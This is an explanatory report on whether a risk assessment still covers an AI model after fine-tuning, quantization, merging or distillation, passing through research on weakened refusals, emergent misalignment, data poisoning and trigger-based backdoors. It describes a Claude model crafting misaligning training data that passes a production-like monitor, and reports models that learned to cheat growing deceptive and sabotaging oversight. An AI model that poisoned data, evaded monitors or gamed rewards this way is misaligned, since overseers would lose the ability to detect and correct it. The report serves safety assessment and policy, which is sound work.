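# When a modified AI model needs its own risk assessment

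## Model versions, modifications and what a risk assessment covers

An AI model's risk assessment is a set of tests and judgements about the harm the model could do. The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators, usually assesses one version of the model before release. Developers update models after release, and anyone with suitable hardware can alter a model once its developer has published it for download. Somebody then has to decide whether the original assessment still holds for the modified version or whether that version needs its own.

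Suppose a developer tests a language model in January, judges the risks acceptable and publishes it. By June, four modified versions exist. A hospital group has fine-tuned the model on clinical notes. A hobbyist has uploaded a 4-bit version small enough to run on a laptop. A third party has merged the model with another that writes better code, and the developer is serving its customers an updated snapshot. Strictly, the January results describe only the version the developer tested then. Applying them to the other four is an inference, and its strength depends on what each change did to the model.

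Real model families are much larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the hosting platform Hugging Face, traced 146 derivatives of one IBM language model, Granite 3.1. Developers also produce variants of their own models. For example, *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) lists its developers' releases of an open model family in formats from 16 bits per weight down to 3.

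### What a version consists of

A language model is a neural network. Its response to an input depends on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that set the strength of each connection. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous and varied body of text, images or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little preparation for answering a user. In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it on examples of good answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. Chatbots learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly in this second stage.

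During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* used checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart in one experiment. A snapshot is a fixed version that someone tests or serves to users, and a single product name can cover a series of snapshots. Bengio and colleagues write that developers often keep deployed models current by fine-tuning them further, without repeating pre-training. The updated snapshot in the January case is therefore most likely the original model plus another round of post-training.

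The boundary between the model and the system around it also matters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrow definition in which a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights and similar numbers) and its architecture, the exact specification of how those parameters turn inputs into outputs. Under this definition, the operator's standing instructions, the setting that controls randomness and any database that supplies facts during use belong to the surrounding system, as do most filters on inputs and outputs.

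Developers use the terms "model" and "system" inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. An assessment may well cover weights, filters and settings together, in which case a person who downloads only the weights gets only part of what the evaluators tested.

### The main kinds of modification

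Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, typically on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. Standard fine-tuning adjusts the model's original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular variant that takes less compute, freezes those weights and trains a small extra set, called an adapter, which works only together with the originals.

Distillation also involves training, but the model being trained is a separate "student", which learns to imitate the outputs of a usually larger "teacher". The student contains none of the teacher's weights, so distillation fits awkwardly among the other modifications. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of how models on Hugging Face build on one another, counted a model as derived only if it took another model's weights and modified them through training, quantization or merging. Shared architecture or code did not qualify.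 By that rule, a student is not derived from its teacher, even though it may have acquired a good part of what the teacher can do. In some experiments, this took as few as 1,000 examples.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. The usual method rounds the original weights without any new training. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen levels, so weights that differed slightly often become equal.

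Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, again without new training. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tested a method for tracing model ancestry on merges in which two descendants of one base model contributed either half each or a quarter and three quarters. Practitioners also say "merge" when they fold a LoRA adapter into its parent model. *Pramana* (2026), a project that fine-tuned language models on a classical Indian school of logic, published an adapter on its own, a full model with the adapter folded in, and 4-bit versions of the full model. One modification can be applied on top of another, so the 4-bit file on someone's laptop may be two or three steps away from anything the original developer tested.

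### Training compute

Researchers and regulators often measure the size of a training effort by its training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines as the total number of operations a computer needs to perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part, and laws in the EU, California and New York set thresholds in it. For large language models of the standard "dense" design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission (2025) gives an approximation in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models:

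C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. The 6 reflects the work for each token. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

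6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Fine-tuning all the weights of this model on 100 million tokens leaves P unchanged, so the compute shrinks in proportion to D. It takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1/33,000 of the original training compute. Quantization uses no training tokens and adds almost no compute. The European Commission's count of cumulative training compute includes the compute used to train all the weights in a merge, but excludes the compute used to train a distillation teacher.

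The figure measures work and is a loose guide to how much behaviour has changed. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues of improvements that developers can make after training, such as fine-tuning and tool use. Most of these improvements raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

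### What an assessment claims

The verdict of a risk assessment rests on three kinds of claims. The first concerns capabilities, meaning what people can get the model to do when they try. One such claim is that skilled testers, after serious effort, could not extract useful help with a biological weapon. The second concerns propensities, meaning what the model tends to do in a given kind of situation, such as how often it hides a failed task from the user. The third is that safeguards, the measures that limit harm from the model, hold up when people try to get round them. Examples of safeguards are trained refusals and a filter on the model's outputs.

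A modification can invalidate one of these claims without affecting another. A model's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Kadadekar (2026) found a similar split in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, which compared small models with their quantized versions on text quality and on how often they refused harmful requests. One 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, scored 8.5 points above its baseline on a standard measure of text quality, but its refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points. The claim that the original model writes acceptable text would still have been true of this version, while the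 claim that it refuses dangerous requests would have been badly wrong. This shows that quantization can invalidate one claim without invalidating the other, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens in the most capable models. The largest models in the study had only about 7 billion parameters, and text quality is very different from dangerous capability.

Fine-tuning a model on specialist virology papers might raise its capability in that field without changing how it refuses requests.

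When a modification invalidates a claim in a risk assessment, the effect depends on how much the verdict relied on that claim. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The verdict on such a model depends on its safeguards, so it no longer holds if a modifier removes them, even though the model's capability is unchanged. If the developer had instead concluded that the model was too weak to help anyone, the same loss of refusals would matter much less, at least for that risk.

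### Two ways to get re-testing wrong

One possible error is to repeat tests for no gain. Pacchiardi and colleagues list changes that cannot affect behaviour, such as a new storage format, different chips and faster algorithms, provided that the outputs stay identical. A full assessment after any of these would waste money. Assessing every member of the Granite 3.1 family separately would mean doing the work 147 times. Even a modification that alters the weights may change too little to justify new tests. In Kadadekar's comparison, the 8-, 6- and 5-bit versions in one common file format all stayed within 3 percentage points of their baselines on refusals, as judged by another language model.

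The opposite error is to miss a real change. Organisations may reuse fine-tuned models from public platforms without repeating the original alignment work, the training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk. The risk can arise even if nobody in the chain intends harm. In experiments on five model families, *SafeGene* (2026) found that fine-tuning for ordinary tasks often made attacks on the models' safety training more successful.

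A modifier who does re-test may also test the wrong thing. After merging its adapter into the model, the *Pramana* project repeated its evaluation to confirm that the answers kept their format and reasoning quality. That suited the project's purpose, but such a check is poor evidence about refusals. Kadadekar compared 45 quantized versions with a baseline and found nine whose text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points, but which lost at least 10 points on refusal.

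A developer pays for its own redundant tests, while a missed change can hurt people who had no say in whether to re-test. This is a reason to lean towards re-testing when the claim in doubt concerns severe harm, but a much weaker one when it concerns, say, the tone of the model's answers.

### Changed risk and responsibility

Whether a modification has changed the risk is an empirical question, while law, contract or company policy determines who has to assess the modified version. In debates, people often conflate the two issues by asking whether the version is "a new model". Pacchiardi and colleagues see no objective answer to that question. They propose ways to measure how far behaviour has changed and leave the threshold to policymakers.

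A modification can make a model more dangerous without creating a legal duty to test it, and the reverse can also happen. A hobbyist's 4-bit version of a model may have lost most of its refusals, yet the hobbyist may have no duty to test anything. A company that uses enough compute to improve a model's Portuguese might cross a compute threshold and acquire legal duties, even though the model is no more dangerous than before.

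The duty to assess risk sometimes falls on someone who cannot do the work. Downstream modifiers are people or companies that modify another developer's model and are not acting on that developer's behalf. Williams and colleagues observe that modifiers may know little about how the developer built the model. Those who fine-tune it through a remote interface never hold the weights. Modifiers can weaken a safeguard without noticing. The original developer knows the model far better but cannot foresee every modification, and it has little oversight of copies that others have downloaded. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to require original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

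Sun and colleagues argue that unclear boundaries make this worse, because two parties may duplicate the same compliance work or neither may do it. In one of their cases, a Shanghai court in September 2025 convicted the two developers of a chat app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court found that components of the app had elicited the material, and it placed the fault with the app's developers rather than with the underlying model. Such a ruling settles who is responsible for a harm, but it does not show whether an earlier assessment of the underlying model would have carried over to the app.

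In the January case, responsibility is easiest to assign for the updated snapshot, because the same developer made both versions. But its risk may be among the hardest to assess, since another round of post-training can change capabilities, propensities and trained refusals all at once.

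## What fine-tuning and further post-training change

Even a small fine-tuning run can change how a model answers questions far outside the fine-tuning data.

### Why a little training can change a lot

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token of a text. To do this well, the model has to learn chemistry and car repair, as well as how fraudsters talk and how sarcastic reviewers write. A base model can therefore continue a user's question in many ways, some helpful and some harmful. Post-training mostly makes some of these continuations likely and others rare, so the finished chatbot still has abilities that it declines to use.

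Fine-tuning shifts the same probabilities again. Each training example pairs an input with a desired answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

loss = sum over all examples of −log p(answer | input)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the desired answer, so the loss falls as that answer becomes more likely. If the model can already produce such answers, small adjustments to its weights are enough. Every answer depends on the same weights, so an adjustment that favours one kind of answer can affect others that the modifier never considered.

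Trained refusals seem especially easy to shift. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reviews two findings from 2024 that help explain why. One research group traced refusals to a single direction in models' internal activity, and another found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If fine-tuning makes a model more likely to open with "Sure" than with an apology, the model can complete the answer using abilities it gained in pre-training.

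An early experiment fits this account. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots on 10 harmful examples and then gave them 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 judged the answers and gave the worst harmfulness score to 88.8% of those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, up from 1.8% before fine-tuning. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after only five weight updates. Ten examples could hardly have taught either model about malware, fraud and nine other subjects, so the models already had the knowledge and had been withholding it by refusing to answer.

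The division of labour is not absolute, since longer training on specialist material can add knowledge as well.

### Gains in capability

The survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, is the usual starting point for estimating how much cheap changes can add. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, converts an improvement on a benchmark into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a score p, and the same model with an enhancement reaches a higher score p\*. Researchers then estimate C′, the compute they would need to train a model that reaches p\* without the enhancement:

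compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. It then outperformed GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks for factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so the fine-tuning improved results on those benchmarks by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of Toolformer's original training compute.

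Some of their other estimates, with the cost of each enhancement:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: fine-tuning to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering benchmark | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |
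| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science and engineering, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | 1 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |

Consistent with the account above, InstructGPT's post-training made the model far better at doing what users asked but left many of its scores unchanged. Step-by-step prompting, in the last row, changes no weights, so even an unmodified model can prove more capable than a test showed if the test left out such techniques.

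Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments for these figures. They based them on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. Learning to use a calculator improves a model's arithmetic, whereas five times as much pre-training would improve almost all its abilities. A large gain in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of new risk in, say, biology. For the same reason, a modifier could raise a model's capability in one dangerous field while barely changing its general scores.

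In response, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer. A developer would introduce protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the one it considers hazardous, leaving room for later enhancements. One way to estimate how large the buffer should be is worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model towards dangerous capability.

The survey predates the spread of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through many intermediate steps before they answer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning had raised its base model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 15.6% to 71.0%. It later said that training its R1 reasoning model cost $294,000, about 5% of the roughly $5.6 million it had reported for DeepSeek-V3, whose base model was the starting point for R1. Other developers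 used much more reinforcement learning. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training.

Post-training thus no longer always uses little compute. Downstream modifiers still typically use little, and every enhancement in the table would fall far below the EU's one-third criterion. But a developer's own next round of reinforcement learning may use much more, and there is little reason to presume that last year's capability results still hold after that kind of update.

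### Weaker refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Someone who removes a model's refusals on purpose knows that the original assessment no longer applies, but fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the same two chatbots for a single pass through either Alpaca or Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of harmful instructions whose answers got the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. For Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly.

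The effect was much weaker than that of deliberately harmful data, and most harmful instructions still did not produce the worst kind of answer. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may work against its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

The damage was uneven. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worse-affected categories, so re-testing only one category could give a misleading picture of the rest. Even with identical data, larger adjustments per training step and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage.

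Qi and colleagues found that adding safety data (harmful requests paired with refusals) reduced harmful answers in every case they tried. Mixing 250 such examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. The method worked better against a small set of examples designed to make the model unconditionally obedient, where 10 safety examples cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. None of the mixtures brought the rate back to its level before fine-tuning. Even if a modifier correctly reports that safety data reduced harmful answers by a third, the original model's refusal results would not carry over to the modified model.

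GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are old models, so their exact rates don't reliably indicate the rates for current models. The direction of the effect has been more consistent, as the *SafeGene* experiments showed in 2026.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce propensities that appear nowhere in the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Around 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training data requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer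 security class.

The second control used the same code and changed only the apparent intent, so the fine-tuned model seemed to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly add flaws to a stranger's program.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on these datasets and asked them 44 unrelated questions. All the wrong-answer datasets produced misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. A version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than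 obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for reviewers to spot.

The effect can occur even when a model isn't shown bad answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only a score for each attempt, which contains far less information than a written answer, yet it became misaligned in many of the domains they tested. They concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

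They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. One feature, which responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text, was more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. On this account, a model learns many characters during pre-training, and training on bad advice makes it more like the characters who would give such advice, so it also takes on their other traits.

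Later work has mostly supported this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency. They induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant structure from a model before any misaligned version of it existed, which is better evidence of a cause than finding the structure afterwards. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that a model can learn the narrow bad behaviour alone, but they had to penalise departures from the original model's output. General misalignment fits the training data with a lower loss and is more robust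 to disturbance, so ordinary fine-tuning tends to reach it first.

### Where the effect is weak or disputed

Emergent misalignment is not inevitable. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned Qwen-Coder-32B, a programming model, but not the general-purpose Qwen-32B. Fine-tuning on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports had a much stronger effect, producing 40% misaligned answers compared with 6% in earlier work. It had some effect even in models with half a billion parameters.

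A commenter on the *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* post objected that Betley and colleagues had hand-picked the questions behind their most striking results, and that their cleanest replication, on a Qwen model, reached a rate of only 4% to 5%. This is a fair criticism of the headline rates, but it casts less doubt on whether the effect exists, because Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and found a consistent difference between training on wrong answers and training on correct ones.

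Their experiments also produced reassuring results. When they mixed secure and insecure code, even mild misalignment appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure, although with health advice, 25% bad examples were enough. Fine-tuning on human-written data led to broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

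A small amount of further training also seemed to undo much of the harm. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, though, some bad behaviours remained above their original levels after considerably more training.

Rao and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such results. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples appeared to realign the model and even protected it against a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Their study covers one model and mostly one dataset, so it does not overturn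 the OpenAI result, but it shows that the effect of a superficial property of the data can easily be mistaken for a change in values.

They also found that StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, gave no strong signal of emergent misalignment. The misaligned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but handled harmful questions largely as before. Qi and colleagues had seen a different problem, with models becoming more likely to comply with harmful requests. A modifier who re-tests only refusals may therefore miss a change in propensities.

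*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on the usual eight questions can misbehave in different ways, so a single score may not adequately describe a model's propensities. It recommends comparing each fine-tuned model with a matched version trained on harmless data, and measuring capability separately so that evaluators do not mistake a confused model for a malicious one.

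Wang and colleagues found the same problem when they trained a model on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Developers also run reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so this risk is not limited to careless customers. According to International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, Anthropic researchers saw all their misalignment measures rise sharply when a model learned to cheat on its training tasks.

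Further post-training can also improve a model's propensities. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as automated researchers had developed training methods that reduced ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery, while preserving measured capability. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and it noted that capabilities it had not measured might have suffered. A developer that wants credit for an improvement needs new results for the modified model, just as it would if the training had made the model worse.

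### Judging a modification by its training data

Inspecting a fine-tuning dataset is much cheaper than re-testing a model, and a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can do it before training starts. Screening works well against obvious harm. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) ran two automated screens, Llama Guard 4 and a GPT-4o judge, over several datasets. They flagged 75.8% and 95.5%, respectively, of a sample of bad medical advice, and both flagged at least 97% of a sample of risky financial advice.

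The same screens flagged almost nothing in a dataset of false statements that did misalign the model, with a highest rate of 2.25% for any of its seven topics. They also could not distinguish this dataset from another set of falsehoods that was presented differently and left the model aligned. The harm filters missed the misaligning dataset because none of its individual sentences was harmful.

A screen can also fail because someone deliberately evades it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed one of Anthropic's Claude models to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. After enough practice against the monitor, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Few real attackers would have unlimited practice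 against the actual monitor, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, the experiment shows that passing such a monitor does not prove the data is safe.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem: the effect of some data depends on what other data accompanies it. In their simplest experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary number lists for users with other names. The resulting model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other names they tried.

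More training does not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long had no effect, and training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists, with no clean data, led to German in at most 4.0% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In Michael's lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly links German to the task. Clean lists show the same task without German, leaving the name as the likelier explanation. They express this in a simple statistical model, in which L is the share of the trait that the new model shows when the name appears:

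L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The variable q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76. If the added data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

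The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an inoculation prompt, which openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model will associate it with the instruction and behave well otherwise. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. After training on the cheating examples alone, the rate was 6.7%. When they made up only 20% of a dataset of the same size, it was 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt it was 4.5%, so a routine test would have missed the increase.

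The size of the effect depended on the type of clean data. Replacing closely matched tasks with general instructions reduced the rate to 9.7%, and using mathematics problems removed the effect. Most of the experiments used LoRA to train small models on data the researchers had built for the purpose, so it is unknown how often the effect occurs by accident.

In other studies, the effect of clean data on poisoned data varies. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing a quarter of the data with clean examples almost eliminated a hidden trait. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* describes a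 method that adds the inoculation prompt only to unsafe examples. With as little as 1% distinct safe data, repeated during training, the unwanted trait spread substantially less, but labelling unsafe examples as safe quickly undid the benefit.

A low percentage of bad data therefore does not guarantee a small effect, and a modifier cannot predict the overall effect by assessing each batch separately and combining the results. Screening can justify rejecting a dataset, but concluding that the original assessment still applies requires testing the trained model.

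### Several modifications in a row

When a model is modified several times, approving each change separately could miss risks that arise from their combination. Clarke and colleagues mixed their data into a single training run, so they did not test whether two successive fine-tunes, each harmless alone, could combine in the same way. Their result makes this a reasonable worry, and other experiments address it more directly.

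Wang and colleagues found that an internal version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users without prompting. Fine-tuning this version on harmless human-written data made the problem worse. Someone who assessed only the fine-tuning would have seen acceptable data and had no reason to expect harm. OpenAI gave a related explanation for the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, saying that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have combined to cause the flattery.

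A later modification can also hide the effects of an earlier one. Clarke and colleagues describe work by Dubiński and others on models with emergent misalignment that researchers had fine-tuned again on helpful, harmless data. The models behaved well on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment returned when a prompt contained cues from the original harmful training. Qi and colleagues had deliberately produced a similar effect in 2023. Their modified GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful instructions without a trigger phrase and 63.3% with one. Evaluators who know the data used in each earlier step can include such cues in their tests, but someone who downloads the latest version from a public platform often doesn't have that information.

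The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose a developer accepts any update that lowers the refusal rate by no more than 3 percentage points, and five updates in a row each lower it by 2. Every update passes if the developer compares it with the previous version, but the fifth version's refusal rate is 10 points lower than that of the model in the original assessment.

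## What distillation, quantization and merging change

The obvious baseline for a fine-tuned model is the model its modifier started from. A distilled or merged model can have several ancestors, each with its own risk assessment or none. A quantized model has a single ancestor and differs from it only by rounding, so people may be inclined to assume the two are the same model.

### How a student learns from a teacher

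In the simplest form of distillation, the developer trains the student on the teacher's answers to a large set of prompts. This requires only the teacher's answers, so anyone who can send a model enough prompts can distil from it.

A developer with fuller access can also use the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, training then pushes the student's probability for every possible next token towards the teacher's. One common loss is:

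loss at one position = sum over all tokens of p_T × log(p_T / p_S)

Here p_T is the teacher's probability for a token and p_S is the student's. The loss is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 10%. A sampled answer will usually contain only "Paris", but the probabilities also show how likely "Lyon" was. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that students trained on a teacher's probabilities picked up its preferences more consistently, and after less training, than students trained on its sampled text.

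In distillation, the student can be a new network with random weights or an existing model. All of a new network's capabilities come from the teacher and the training data. An existing model already has knowledge, tendencies and refusals, so distillation amounts to fine-tuning it on another model's answers. The resulting model derives from both the original student and the teacher.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The training data consisted of 800,000 samples generated with R1, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. Judged by its weights, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is therefore a derivative of Qwen, not R1.

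### What passed from R1 to its students

Much of R1's reasoning ability did reach the students. DeepSeek reported these scores, in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
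| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest student in the table came within 10 points of its teacher on all three tests. It also did much better than a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. For a model this small, training on a stronger model's answers worked better than reinforcement learning and took less compute.

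The 7-billion-parameter student solved about six times as many competition math problems as GPT-4o but did no better on the science questions. Perhaps a small model can learn a way of working through problems more easily than a large stock of facts. An assessment of the starting model would understate this student's mathematical ability, while an assessment of R1 would overstate the student's knowledge of science.

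R1's safeguards were less likely to carry over to the students. DeepSeek had trained R1 to give safe answers, using rewards from a grader trained on 106,000 labelled examples. DeepSeek's own chat service also has a filter that reviews suspicious conversations and can retract answers. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions, and the filter cut this to 8.5%. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, the filter cut the rate from 85.9% to 4.3%.

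The filter stayed on DeepSeek's servers, and DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the student models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied two of them and found no documented safety-specific training for either. Any caution they learned had to come from R1's example answers or from the existing models that DeepSeek trained on those answers.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six students with the Instruct versions of the same Qwen and Llama models, which their developers had prepared for chat. Four students were worse at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions. The 14-billion-parameter student had the largest fall, from 91.6% to 81.9%. However, when asked risky questions directly, four students gave harmful answers less often than their Instruct counterparts. The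 other two gave harmful answers about 1% of the time, while their counterparts gave none.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of distillation, because DeepSeek started five of the six students from versions without the Instruct post-training. Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from the same model that Zhang and colleagues compared it with. That student was worse than the original model at recognising risky content (82.6% against 87.4%), but it also gave harmful answers less often (3.5% against 6.9%).

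Distillation can pass safe behaviour to a student model when the developer aims for it. In *SafeSteer* (2026), developers had altered the teacher so heavily towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned its safety behaviour without also learning to refuse harmless requests so often. A developer who distils only for mathematics has no reason to expect the same result.

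### Traits that pass through unrelated data

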